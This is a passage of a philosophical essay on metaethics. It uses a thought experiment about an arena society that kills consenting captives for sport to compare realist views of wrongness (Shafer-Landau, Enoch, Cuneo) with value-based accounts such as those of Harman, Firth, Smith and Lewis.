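# Whether Wrongness Is Independent of What Anyone Values or Only the Violation of Values People Hold

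## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is. It examines what it is for an act to be wrong, while ordinary ethics examines which acts are wrong. One of the oldest disputes in metaethics is about whether wrongness depends on values, meaning the ends, standards or principles by which people guide and judge conduct. Some philosophers hold that an act can be wrong whatever anyone values. Others hold that to call an act wrong is to say that it violates values that some person or group holds, or would hold after enough thought. Both sides condemn murder but disagree about what makes it wrong.

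Suppose a society kills its war captives for sport in an arena. Everyone in it endorses the practice, including the captives, who grew up with it and would have watched from the stands if their side had won. Everyone knows exactly what dying there is like. They have thought the matter through, their views are consistent, and further information or reflection would not change their minds. The captives still feel terror and would rather live, much as a conscript can endorse conscription and still dread combat. Is the killing wrong, and if so, what makes it wrong?

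In most real atrocities the victims object, so anyone who ties wrongness to values can point to the victims' values. That answer is unavailable in the arena case. The case also sharpens a difficulty that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in 1740, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* reprints. Hume wrote that if you examine a wilful murder for the fact you call vice, you find "only certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts". A visitor to the arena could list the spears, the wounds, the fear and the cheering, and the organisers would agree with every item, yet she says the killing is wrong and they say it is fine. There are three possible explanations, each with able defenders. The organisers may have missed a further fact about the killing. The visitor may be applying a standard she brought from home. Or the wrongness may already be on the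 list, under a name like "terror inflicted for fun", and the organisers fail to recognise it.

### Independent of what?

Calling wrongness "objective" or "independent of us" is vague until we specify what about us it is independent of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the example of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon, and would be even if we all believed otherwise. It is also worth $1,000, but it would be worth less if we all thought it was. The question is whether wrongness is like the diamond's composition or like its price.

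A moral truth might be independent of opinion in the sense that believing an act to be fine does not make it fine. This requirement is weak, and Street (2006), an opponent of realism, shows in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that antirealists can easily meet it. Suppose a person has a reason to do something exactly when she would judge so in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her principles and particular judgements have been adjusted until they fit together. She can then be wrong about her reasons today, because today's judgement may not survive the adjustment, even though her reasons still come from her attitudes. An arena official who has never thought about the games could be mistaken about them in the same way, but his society could not, because the case stipulates that it has already done this thinking.

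Realists want something stronger, which Street, following the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, calls stance-independence. A moral truth is stance-independent when nobody's attitudes, choices or endorsement make it true, including the attitudes people would have after ideal reflection. In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Cuneo defines a stance as an attitudinal state or activity, actual or counterfactual, and calls a fact stance-independent if one can give a full metaphysical account of it without mentioning any stance. If the wrongness of the arena killings is stance-independent, the whole society can be wrong about them permanently, even after ideal reflection.

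Hardly anyone believes the even stronger claim that wrongness is independent of minds altogether. Whether a death was murder or an accident depends on what the killer intended. In Street's example, the claim that Hitler was morally depraved would have been false if he had valued peace and human rights. Realists accept this, but add that, given what he did value, no one's view of the matter, including his own, makes the claim true. Finlay (2007) remarks in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, a survey of the field, that morality could hardly be wholly independent of attitudes when so much of it is about them.

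On one account, the arena killings are wrong because they inflict terror and death for amusement. Neither the crowd's opinion nor anything it would endorse on reflection changes that. But without minds, there would be no terror to inflict. The account therefore makes wrongness independent of opinion and idealised attitudes but dependent on minds, which is the position most realists want to hold.

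Street challenges the view that pain is bad independently of anyone's attitudes by asking what counts as pain. If a sensation can count as pain even when the person who has it does not mind it, then a patient with a broken leg could be in pain while a drug makes the sensation enjoyable. He would have good reasons to let the leg heal, but it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to end it. Suppose instead that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature that has it feels it, before any reflection, as something to escape. Then its badness depends on the creature's own reaction, which Street classes as an evaluative attitude.

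Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, answers that this is a straw man. Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never claimed that value was independent of the felt responses that make a sensation painful, and Skarsaune would define realism as independence from our beliefs or judgements. That seems right for the arena. The captive's terror is among the facts to be judged, just as the killer's intention is. The realist needs to claim only that the correctness of the standard applied to those facts (do not terrify people to death for fun) does not depend on anyone accepting it. Street still has a point, because anyone who bases wrongness on suffering has allowed one kind of attitude to matter, and has to explain why the captive's dread counts against the games when his considered approval does not count for them.

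"Objective" also gets confused with "the same for everyone". Someone might think that different castes have different duties simply because that is how the universe is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that person is a relativist, because the duties vary with the group, and also fully a realist, because no one's attitudes explain the variation. Conversely, if every possible person would converge on the same values after reflection, one morality would bind everybody but would still come from attitudes.

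### Chosen, held, shared and idealised values

A person holds a value when it guides how she acts and judges, and people never chose most of the values they hold. Critics of value-based accounts of morality often say that these accounts make morality depend on values we have chosen, which suggests that we could choose differently tomorrow, but few defenders mean this. Street's argument against realism depends on our values being mostly unchosen. She thinks that natural selection has strongly shaped them, so that nearly everyone thinks their children's survival is worth protecting, and that explicit moral judgement developed late, building on tendencies we share with other animals.

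A value is shared when the members of a group hold it in common. Some philosophers tie wrongness to shared values because one person's values seem an inadequate basis for blaming anyone else. Other accounts appeal to idealised values, those a person would have with full information and coherent reflection. Finlay's example is Michael Smith, who holds that what a person ought to do depends on what a fully rational and informed version of that person would want the actual one to do. Smith also thinks moral claims can be true only if all such idealised people would converge on common desires. He could therefore reject the arena case by saying that people who reasoned that well would stop endorsing the games. It is unclear whether he is entitled to say this, since their reflection starts from what they already care about.

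Some defenders do use the word "chosen", but for a hypothetical choice. Milo (1995), in *Contractarian Constructivism*, proposes that an act is wrong just in case rational contractors, under suitably idealised conditions, would choose a social order that prohibits it. On Milo's view, no moral principles are true before the contractors agree, so they are not trying to discover any. Milo says that an act's being prohibited by their agreement is "what its moral wrongness consists in"; the agreement does not bind people as a promise would. Views of this kind are called constructivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes as the position that an idealised process of deliberation, choice or agreement determines whatever truths there are about what we ought to do.

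What a value-based account implies about the arena depends on these differences. If wrongness is the violation of values that the people involved hold or share, the killing is not wrong, and reflection will not make it wrong. If it is the violation of what Milo's contractors would choose, the killing may well be wrong, depending on who the contractors are and what they care about. If it is the violation of the visitor's own values, she is right when she calls the killing wrong, but the organisers may see no reason to care.

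### Realism, natural properties and reduction

Moral realism, as used here, is the view that some moral claims are true and that the basic ones are true stance-independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) uses the label more broadly, requiring only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them be true. It treats independence as an extra that some realists add. By that standard Milo might count as a realist, though he denies that there are any stance-independent moral facts. The encyclopedia's article on anti-realism distinguishes a minimal realism from a robust one that includes objectivity. It also quotes Crispin Wright, who thought that someone announcing herself a realist has usually "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". The robust sense is more useful here because the minimal one does not separate the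 two camps.

Realists disagree about what kind of thing wrongness is. Naturalists think it is a natural property, roughly one that the sciences and ordinary observation can study, as they study pain, health or cooperation. Non-naturalists think it is neither identical with nor reducible to any such property. The British philosopher G. E. Moore made this the central dispute of the subject in 1903 and later conceded that his own treatment of it had been hopelessly confused.

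The word "natural" is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight proposals. One is that natural properties are those the natural sciences study, but this implies that a property no one ever investigated could not be natural. Changing "study" to "fit for scientific study" does not explain what makes a property fit.

A second proposal is that natural properties are the ones that figure in causal explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) objects that a supernatural being could cause things too. According to Finlay, the naturalist Paul Bloomfield argues that being healthy and being alive are plainly natural but play no essential part in causal explanation.

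The most popular proposal defines natural facts as those we can learn only from experience. This test classifies some philosophers oddly. Shafer-Landau believes that natural facts entirely constitute moral ones, which sounds like naturalism, but he calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks we can know some moral truths by intuition. Finlay points out that mathematics counts as non-natural on this test, yet non-naturalists would be no happier to hear that wrongness is a mathematical property than that it is a psychological one. He concludes that they mostly object to morality turning out to be *anything else*. He would draw the line there, though he admits that this would class some self-described naturalists as non-naturalists.

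Reduction is the claim that being wrong is nothing more than having some other property, which can be described without moral words. The standard example is the claim that goodness is just pleasure. Philosophers have used "reduction" both for a claim about words, that "good" can be defined in non-moral vocabulary, and for a claim about the things themselves. The claim about things can be true when the claim about words is false. "Water" does not mean "H2O", since people used the word competently for centuries before anyone knew any chemistry, but water is H2O. The claim about things is also unclear. If goodness is identical with pleasure, then pleasure is equally identical with goodness, but people who speak of reducing one thing to another usually imply that the reduced thing is less basic.

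Whether a property is natural, whether it is reducible and whether it is stance-independent are separate questions. The basic properties of physics are natural but cannot be reduced to anything more basic. Someone who thinks that wrongness is just being forbidden by God reduces it to something that is not natural. Milo reduces wrongness to facts about a hypothetical choice, so on his view it depends on stances. A philosopher who says that the arena killings are wrong, and that their wrongness just is the infliction of needless suffering, also offers a reduction, but hers holds whatever anyone would choose. She agrees with the non-naturalist that the arena society could be mistaken, and with Milo that wrongness is nothing over and above the facts that Hume's observer could list. The choice between a wrongness independent of all values and a wrongness made of them therefore leaves out her view,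 which many philosophers share.

### What the word means, what it picks out, and why anyone should heed it

Finlay divides the debate over realism into four parts, but for the arena case we need to separate only three questions: what the visitor means by "wrong", what property of the killings, if any, makes her claim true, and why the organisers should care.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose careful study showed that in the arena's language the word we translate as "wrong" means "what the crowd would boo". The visitor could still ask whether the killings have the property *she* has in mind, and facts about the arena's language would not answer her. Kahane (2013), in *Must metaethical realism make a semantic claim?*, argues more generally that robust realism is a claim about what exists and needs no claim about what ordinary speakers mean. If he is right,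 realism could be true even if everyday moral talk is not realist. Expressivists and error theorists both reject the two descriptions this debate began with, but they disagree about the word "wrong". Expressivists deny that its function is to pick out a property, while error theorists think that it is meant to pick one out but that nothing corresponds to it.

The question about the organisers is about authority, which is a normative matter. "Normative" covers what ought to be done, or what there is reason to do, rather than only what is the case. "Good", "wrong" and "reason" are normative terms, unlike "pink" and "shiny". Parfit argued that philosophers who seem to disagree about the normative are using the term for different things, and Finlay (2019), in *Defining Normativity*, sets out to test whether they are. The strongest authority that anyone claims for morality is that it gives categorical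 reasons, which apply to a person whatever that person wants or values. If there are such reasons, the organisers have reason to stop the games even though stopping would serve nothing they care about now or would care about on reflection.

A theory can say what wrongness is without settling whether a given individual would be rational to avoid it. Milo deliberately treats these as separate issues, and on his view the contractors fix only which acts are wrong. Many non-naturalists find this separation unacceptable. They think that if the organisers could fully recognise a property and still have no reason to act on it, that property would not be wrongness. Error theorists such as Richard Joyce agree with them about what wrongness would have to be like, but conclude that it doesn't exist.

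The later disputes divide along these lines, though participants often move between questions without saying so. Moore began with meaning, claiming that no definition of "good" in other terms could be right, and drew a conclusion about the property. His critics mostly attack that inference. Whether the visitor and the organisers are disagreeing or talking past each other is a question about meaning, and how anyone could detect a wrongness that no one's values explain is a question about the property. The complaint that reduction turns ethics into a game of definitions gets much of its force from a worry about authority, though it sounds like a complaint about words. The worry is that the organisers could accept a definition of "wrong", agree that their games fit it, and go on holding them.

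## The case for a wrongness that does not depend on anyone's values

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers treated non-naturalism as dead. Moore's open question argument had persuaded many of them that nobody could define goodness in natural terms, but few could believe in the property he offered instead. The view has since recovered, and Faraci (2012), reviewing David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously*, gives Russ Shafer-Landau the most credit. Sepielli, in another review of the book, thought that broadly non-naturalist realism might even have become the majority view among normative theorists. Non-naturalists agree that the arena killings would be wrong whatever anyone valued, but they explain this in different ways.

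### Shafer-Landau, Enoch and *The Moral Universe*

Shafer-Landau's definition in *Moral Realism* (2003) concerns moral standards, the general principles that determine which acts are wrong. He holds that some of these standards are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's ratifying them from any actual or hypothetical point of view. "Do not kill people for sport" would be one such standard. The definition rules out basing the truth of moral standards on majority opinion, the values the organisers would hold after reflection, the agreement of Milo's contractors, or, as Kantians do, the structure of practical reasoning itself.

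Shafer-Landau also thinks that moral facts necessarily give people reasons, and that a person is practically rational only so far as moral reasons move her. He therefore seems committed to a necessary link between what is wrong and what fully rational people would avoid. *Rationalist realism and constructivist accounts of morality*, an essay on his book, concludes that his division between realists and constructivists is misleading, because a full realist can accept links of this kind. The essay is right about the link, but stance-independence is a claim about which side of the link explains the other. A perfect thermometer's reading always matches the temperature, and the temperature explains the reading. Shafer-Landau can say that wrongness likewise explains the responses of fully rational people, while a constructivist thinks those responses are what make an act wrong.

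Shafer-Landau thinks that natural facts entirely constitute moral ones, but he denies that wrongness is identical with any set of natural facts. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this to a familiar view of the mind. A human and an octopus might both be in pain though quite different physical states make up the pain in each, so pain cannot be identical with either state. Similarly, killing captives for sport and cheating a widow are both wrong, though they have almost nothing in common that a physicist or psychologist could describe.

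Enoch calls his version robust realism and describes it in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007) as the view that there are irreducibly normative truths, which we "discover rather than create or construct". These include all truths about what there is reason to do, whether the decision is to see a dentist or to close an arena. Mancuso (2017) explains in *Enoch's "Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought" Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality* that, for Enoch, moral facts depend on natural ones but are a kind of their own. Enoch also rejects quietism, which accepts moral truths but denies that they add anything to what exists. Hartry Field wrote that Enoch's book ranked pretty high "on the scale of texts arguing for an obviously false conclusion", a remark Faraci found on its back cover.

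The most elaborate recent statement of the position is Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's *The Moral Universe* (2024). It relies on the notion of essence, or what it is to be a thing. Having three sides is part of the essence of a triangle, but being drawn in chalk is not. They argue that the moral status of certain kinds of act is also part of what those acts are, so that killing people for sport is wrong by its essence, while the spears and feast days of the arena killings are accidental. They also use essence to define non-naturalism, as the view that some moral properties are normative by nature, so nobody could say what those properties are without mentioning their normativity.

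This gives them an account of why no stance is involved. A full answer to what makes killing for sport wrong mentions what killing for sport is, and that does not depend on anyone's approval or disapproval. Cuneo defends stance-independence through such appeals to essences. The worry is that "it belongs to the essence" may be only a grander way of saying "it just is". At *Exploring The Moral Universe*, a 2025 Harvard University workshop on the book, Matt Bedke gave a talk titled "Moral Essence: A God of the Gaps?" Every explanation ends somewhere, and no one objects that we cannot say why triangles have three sides. But everyone who understands the word "triangle" agrees that they do, while the arena society does not agree that wrongness belongs to the nature of its games, so the non-naturalist needs some argument that it does.

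### Compromise over tennis, but not over cruelty

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch writes that thoughts of morality's objectivity become "almost irresistible" when we begin to reflect on ordinary moral practice, though he treats this only as a starting point. In his argument from impartiality, he tries to use one feature of that practice as evidence for objectivity.

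Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would like to see a film and the other would like to play tennis. Enoch thinks that neither may simply insist, and that they should take turns or toss a coin, since they differ only in what they happen to want. But if one of the plans involves causing dogs serious pain, and they disagree about whether that is wrong, the friend who thinks it wrong should not offer to toss a coin.

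The argument assumes, in order to refute it, that moral judgements are just preferences. The quarrel about the dogs is then a conflict of preferences. Enoch's principle of Impartiality holds that in such a conflict each party should step back from what she wants and accept an even-handed solution, and that it is morally wrong to stand one's ground. So the friend who objects to cruelty ought to compromise. Since she plainly ought not to, moral judgements are not just preferences. Enoch adds that moral disputes are like factual ones, in which one may stand one's ground. If I know the way to your grandmother's house and you are mistaken about it, I need not flip a coin to decide which road we take.

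Enoch knowingly uses impartiality, a moral principle about how to treat people, to argue against a theory of what morality is. In *How Objectivity Matters* (2010), an earlier version of the argument, he concludes that metaethics is not morally neutral, at least in one sense of neutrality. His approach seems fair, because if a theory of wrongness implies that we should compromise with a torturer, that counts against the theory.

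Enoch refutes a view he calls caricaturised subjectivism, which hardly anyone holds. His argument becomes interesting if it also applies to accounts on which wrongness depends on more considered attitudes, and he thinks it does. A defender of such an account could reply that moral attitudes are special and permit people to stand firm, but Enoch objects that this reply is ad hoc unless she has an independent reason for it.

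Manne and Sobel suggest in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* that we may stand firm when it is particularly important that we get our way, whatever kind of disagreement we are having. They test this with pairs of cases that match in importance but differ in whether the dispute is moral. Suppose two friends are going to volunteer, and disagree mildly about whether it is morally better to help struggling film-makers or to teach tennis to troubled teenagers. Their disagreement is moral, but they should still compromise. Now suppose a man agrees that torturing dogs is wrong but wants to do it anyway, because he is thoroughly bad. He and his friend have no moral disagreement, but the friend should still stand firm. In another pair, a wife refuses to share a shrimp dinner with her husband, in one version because she thinks eating shrimp is wrong and in the other because she finds it disgusting.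 Manne and Sobel think she may hold out in both.

Enoch offers a case on the other side, in which the only two doctors in a town are both grieving and each would prefer not to work. A great deal is at stake for each of them, but neither may insist on staying at home while the other covers the shifts. Manne and Sobel reply that covering the shifts is even more important than giving either doctor time off. If the two were hospital clowns, they say, both might be entitled to stay at home. Enoch also concedes that Impartiality has many exceptions (you don't owe me one of your two watches because I want both) and that he has no general account of where it holds.

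Sepielli defends the same conclusion without giving up Impartiality. In a dispute about torturing a dog, the dog is a third party, and an impartial solution that counts its interests will favour leaving it alone. Enoch's objection to a similar suggestion is that impartiality would still give the torturer's wishes some weight, when they should have none. Sepielli answers that an impartial person can hold that everyone matters without holding that every preference does, and so can disregard a taste for cruelty altogether. He also doubts that the argument applies to expressivists, who can say that the dog's pain makes the torture wrong, whatever anyone feels about it.

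These replies work less well for the arena. If the captives are the third party, their terror and their wish to live count against the games, but their considered approval counts in favour. If importance decides the matter, we have to ask to whom, since by the organisers' values the games matter more than the lives. Manne and Sobel admit that a subjectivist who recognises only personal importance may be in trouble here, and leave open whether subtler theories can explain an impersonal kind. The visitor could still say that she values tolerance about dinner and obstinacy about killing, so by her own values she should stand firm. Sepielli mentions this defence of subjectivism in a footnote, crediting Devlin Russell, and remarks that calling it a poor explanation seems to presuppose that subjectivism is false. Enoch's argument therefore defeats the idea that moral views are like tastes in restaurants,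 but not the position of someone whose values include views about when to compromise.

Enoch's argument also does not favour non-naturalism in particular. A philosopher who identifies wrongness with the infliction of needless suffering can refuse as firmly as Enoch to settle the question about the dogs by tossing a coin. Enoch needs a different argument to show that normative truths are irreducible.

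### What deliberation requires

Most of us believe in electrons, though nobody has seen one, because our best explanations of what we do see need them. Some philosophers defend belief in numbers the same way. Irreducible moral facts seem to do badly on this test. We can explain why the visitor condemns the killing and the organisers approve of it by describing their upbringings, without mentioning wrongness. Enoch accepts that irreducibly normative truths are not indispensable to explanation. He argues, first in his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), that they are indispensable to deliberation, and that this is just as good a reason to believe in them.

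When a young man deliberates about whether to take over his father's post at the arena, it seems to him that there is a better answer and that he could miss it. This distinguishes deliberating from predicting what he will do, or from picking arbitrarily between two identical loaves. Enoch thinks that anyone who deliberates in earnest is committed to there being right answers that her choice does not create, and that creatures like us cannot rationally give up deliberating. He also argues that if we cannot rationally give up a project, and the project requires belief in something, we have reason to think that thing exists. It follows that we have reason to believe in objective, irreducible truths about what to do.

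Deliberation may not need so much. Another review of Enoch's book distinguishes everyday deliberation, such as whether to keep working or go home, from a deeper kind, named after Thomas Nagel, about what is worth pursuing at all. The reviewer suspects that everyday deliberation is unavoidable but requires no normative beliefs, while Nagelian deliberation requires them but is avoidable. Sepielli adds that a strong appearance does not always commit us to anything. A stick in water looks bent, but someone who knows about refraction is under no pressure to believe that it is. If the young man is persuaded that there are no objective reasons, he can treat the feeling that there are as a similar illusion. The feeling may even be useful. Sepielli cites psychological work by Peter Gollwitzer suggesting that people's confidence in the conditions for success rises while they are acting and falls when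 they step back. A temporary boost that helps us act doesn't oblige us to keep the belief afterwards.

The deepest objection is that a belief can be indispensable and still false. Perhaps no one can deliberate without feeling that her choice is free in a sense that physics rules out. That would be a fact about us, and it would not make the choice free in that sense. Sepielli puts the point in terms of a "deliberation-friendly" world. We could infer what exists from what deliberation needs if we had reason to think the world suits our deliberating, but Enoch gives us none.

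Enoch answers that explanation is in the same position. We infer that electrons exist because our best explanations need them, and in doing so we assume that the world is the kind of place that good explanations describe. Any evidence for that assumption would rest on the same kind of inference. He therefore thinks we are entitled to rely on explanation because we are essentially explaining creatures, who cannot rationally stop explaining. He concludes that we may also rely on deliberation, since we are essentially deliberating creatures too.

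The comparison makes it harder to believe in electrons while dismissing Enoch's reasons out of hand, but it does not show that the two are equally well supported. Enoch offers what he calls a vindication of explanation, an account that shows our reliance on it in a good light, rather than a proof that it is reliable. Sepielli points out that if a vindication may be circular, the most natural one is that the world does seem to suit explanation. People who relied on their explanations of electricity built radios that worked. If the young man deliberates under the false impression that there are objective reasons, no comparable failure would reveal his mistake. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, responds to this kind of worry by arguing that belief in robust normative facts is indispensable for creatures like us to be successful inquirers. This ties the belief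 more closely to the pursuit of truth than Enoch's appeal to practical choice does.

Even if the deliberation argument succeeds completely, it shows the young man only that his question has a right answer, which could be to take the post. Enoch reaches a conclusion about morality by combining this argument, which is meant to show that there are irreducibly normative truths of some kind, with the impartiality argument, which is meant to show that morality is objective. His case for realism about wrongness therefore has the weaknesses of both arguments.

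### Moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau proposed in 2014 that some moral claims, which they called moral fixed points, are true because of the nature of the concepts in them. Their examples include the claims that recreational slaughter of other people is wrong, that torturing someone merely for being a nuisance is wrong, and that we have some moral reason to help a person in distress if we can do it easily and at little cost to ourselves. The claims concern beings like us in a world like ours, and "wrong" here means wrong in a way that other considerations might outweigh.

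The argument depends on a traditional view of concepts as abstract ways of thinking that different people can share, rather than words or ideas in anyone's head. On this view, each concept has a nature that determines what it applies to, and a claim is a conceptual truth when the natures of its concepts guarantee it. The concept of a bachelor guarantees that bachelors are unmarried, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that the concept of wrongness guarantees that recreational slaughter is wrong. They point to four signs that this claim is a conceptual truth. If it is true, it could not have been false. A code that left out all claims of this sort would not be a moral code, just as a game without moves would not be chess. Denying the claim bewilders people who understand it. And anyone who can know it can know it by reflection alone. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, the claim's truth does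 not depend on anyone's values or require any mysterious extra fact.

But people do deny the fixed points, and they seem to know what the words mean. Error theorists, who have often taught moral philosophy for decades, think that nothing is wrong, so they deny that slaughter is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that such a person has a conceptual deficiency. She may still grasp the concept well enough but fail to acknowledge where it plainly applies, perhaps because a clever argument has impressed her. Conceptual truths are not always obvious, even to people who understand the words. Philosophers commonly held that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963.

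Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, give a better explanation of how the error theorist can understand the words. A Christian might hold that no faith counts as Christianity unless it includes the claim that God rewards benevolence. That does not make the claim a conceptual truth, because it is not a conceptual truth that God exists. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. In the same way, they argue, our concepts guarantee only that *if* anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. An error theorist can accept this and still hold that nothing is wrong. The claim that bachelors are unmarried needs no such condition, since being a bachelor is just being an unmarried man.

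An error theorist still has to account for the four signs, and Evers and Streumer suggest how. She can accept that the claims would be necessary if they were true, and knowable by reflection if they were knowable. She can explain the bewilderment by pointing out that error theory is emotionally hard to accept. This seems enough to answer the charge of deficiency.

It does not protect the organisers, who are not error theorists. Presumably they think that theft and treachery are wrong, and if they share our concept of wrongness, the conditional claim commits them to accepting that recreational slaughter is wrong too. Their best reply is that they have a different concept. Evers and Streumer describe an "anti-moralist", whose concept of the "wrong-anti" guides and motivates him just as "wrong" guides us, but for whom it is wrong-anti to *stop* people from slaughtering others for fun. We say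 that he should use our concept, and he says that we should-anti use his. If the natures of concepts were enough to make such claims true, his claim would be as true as ours, and the theory would no longer look like realism.

Evers and Streumer note that a more traditional non-naturalist can break the deadlock by holding that wrongness is a real property of some acts and that no act has wrongness-anti. Bengson and colleagues do this in *The Moral Universe* by applying the idea of essence to acts as well as concepts, so that being wrong is part of what recreational slaughter is, whichever concepts anyone uses to think about it. This restores the realism, but also the commitment to non-natural facts that the fixed-points view was meant to make optional. The bewilderment a denial provokes is at least some evidence about our concepts, but it is weaker evidence about the nature of slaughter, since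 the anti-moralist will be just as bewildered by us.

### What the theory implies about the arena

For a non-naturalist, the organisers, the crowd and the captives all have a false belief about the killings, and reflection may never correct it. The truth of the principle that condemns killing people for amusement does not depend on the visitor either, so the killings would be just as wrong if she went home, changed her mind or had never existed. On this view, the organisers have a categorical reason to stop, meaning one that applies to them whatever they value.

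The theory allows that the visitor could be as wrong about some practice of her own as they are about theirs. It does not imply that the organisers have made a mistake in logic or missed anything they could see or measure. The fixed point about slaughter shows only that the killing is wrong so far as it goes, so an organiser could accept it and reply that the captives' own approval outweighs the wrong. Most of us would say that growing up with the games cannot give a person's approval that much weight. The theory does not settle this further moral judgement, and the non-naturalist has to defend it on its merits like anyone else.

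The reviewer of Shafer-Landau's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the hardest part of the view to believe is that moral error could be permanent and undetectable. There could be facts about distant stars that nobody will ever know, but it makes little sense to suppose that nobody could ever discover the correct way to arrange knives and forks. The reviewer argues that moral systems seem closer to table manners than to stars, since people developed them to deal with their own needs, interests and purposes.

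A realist can accept this as a history of moral codes. The arena society's code grew up to serve that society's purposes, and it permits the games. The realist's claim is about whether the code is any good, which its history does not settle. The comparison with etiquette fails because there is little to be right about in the use of cutlery beyond what people have agreed, whereas a code can treat the captives badly even if everyone accepts it. The reviewer can reply that needs, interests and purposes may also explain what makes a code good or bad, with the advantage that both sides already believe in them.

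## Wrongness as the violation of values people hold

Value-based accounts try to explain wrongness using only the fact that people have values, which everyone in the debate accepts. They differ over whose values count and what those people would have to know or think through first. Several of the philosophers who worked out these details defined "right", "ought" or "value" and left the definition of "wrong" to be inferred.

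### Disapproval and agreement

On the simplest account, the values that count are those of whoever is speaking.

> An act is wrong if and only if the person who calls it wrong disapproves of it.

An essay in Boston Review explains the view that wrongness is the violation of values people hold, along with its defects. On the simplest version, "Stealing is wrong" is just another way of saying "I disapprove of stealing", so a moral fact is a psychological fact, though ordinary grammar hides this. But then someone who disapproves of interracial dating speaks truly when she calls it immoral. Two people who disagree about stealing also seem not to contradict each other, since each reports only her own attitude. If wrongness depends instead on the community's disapproval, they can contradict each other, but slavery is permissible in a community that endorses it.

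The American philosopher Gilbert Harman based morality on a group's agreement rather than its opinions. According to the PhilPapers abstract of his *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), morality arises when people reach a tacit understanding about their relations with one another, and an important class of moral judgements makes sense only in relation to some such understanding.

> It is wrong of a person to do something if and only if doing it violates an implicit agreement she shares with whoever is judging her.

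People make a tacit agreement when they intend to behave in certain ways on the understanding that others will too. Harman thought such an agreement explained why most of us consider harming people much worse than failing to help them. Rich and poor alike gain from a rule against harm, but the rich would lose from a strong rule of mutual aid, so the agreement includes a strict rule against harm and only a weak one requiring mutual aid.

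For Harman, the agreement has to include the person judged because a moral demand gives her a compelling reason to comply, and she has a reason only if sound reasoning could bring her to act on it. The law, by contrast, applies to everyone in the country whether or not they have any reason to obey. Harman (1978) concludes in *What is Moral Relativism?* that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only through ignorance, bad reasoning or some other defect that is not itself moral. He doubts that everyone who rejects a demand has such a defect. He thinks some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and have made no mistake of fact or logic.

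This is the background to his notorious claim in the 1975 paper that it sounds odd to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the extermination of the Jews, or that Hitler ought not to have done it. These sentences suggest that Hitler could be moved by the considerations that move us, and Harman thought that he could not. We can still judge him more harshly, by calling him evil and his acts monstrous, because those words do not imply that he had a reason to act otherwise. But "it was wrong of Hitler" may sound odd merely because it is such an understatement, and an understatement can be true.

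In a later note, Harman describes trying a cleaner case on his students. Invulnerable Martians land on Earth, do not care about human beings at all, and have no reason to spare us. Harman asks whether it would be wrong of them to harm us. Some students say no, and he suggests the question as a test of whether someone is intuitively a relativist.

Harman also answers the charge that relativism depends on a universal morality. If a demand binds one person and not another because only one of them accepts it, both seem to be bound by a deeper principle that people should live by what they accept. He replies that the only demand on both of them is to be rational, and that this is not a moral demand.

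### Observers and advisers

A bigot's disapproval does not seem to make anything wrong, and in the words of the blog Philosophy Etc (2009), "some of us value some pretty crazy things". Other accounts therefore base wrongness on what people would value in better conditions. Roderick Firth proposed the best-known of these accounts in 1952.

> An act is wrong if and only if any ideal observer would disapprove of it.

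Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, has no stake in the outcome and no special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth's definition of wrongness does not mention the speaker, because he wanted a standard that was the same for everyone. On Richard Brandt's version, an act is wrong if I, the speaker, would feel obliged not to do it if I were normal, impartial and fully informed. Harman reports that Brandt suggested this in 1954 as an analysis of the Hopi word closest to "wrong". If I would feel this obligation under those conditions and you would not, Brandt's version allows me to truly call the act wrong and you to truly deny it. On Firth's, the act is not wrong, because not every ideal observer would condemn it.

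Michael Smith replaces the observer with an adviser, in a view he developed most fully in 1994.

> An act is wrong if and only if everyone's fully rational self, including the agent's, would want the agent not to do it.

The rational self advises the actual person, and may advise something she would not do herself. Suppose a visitor to the arena has a violent temper. Her fully rational self, who has no temper, would debate calmly with the organisers, but might want the actual visitor to write a letter instead.

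In his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with David Lewis and Mark Johnston, Smith explains why he demands agreement. The people of Leningrad fought for their city out of love, and they knew they would have loved Berlin if they had grown up there. They could dislike Berliners, but it would have been absurd to think that Berliners were mistaken to love Berlin. People who fight for justice do think that those who care nothing for it are mistaken. Smith says we would rightly panic if we came to believe that our concern for justice was merely a product of our upbringing, because we could then only dislike selfish people, as we might dislike people who grin constantly, and not disapprove of them. He thinks that disapproval makes sense only if reason requires moral concern of everyone.

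*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999) defines values as the things we would be disposed to value in ideal conditions. This definition can be extended to wrongness.

> An act is wrong if and only if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value people's not doing it.

López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, explains each part of the definition. To value something is to desire to desire it. For example, López de Sa desired cigarettes but wanted to be rid of the desire, so he did not value smoking. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, and "we" means the speaker and everyone whose dispositions to value are like hers.

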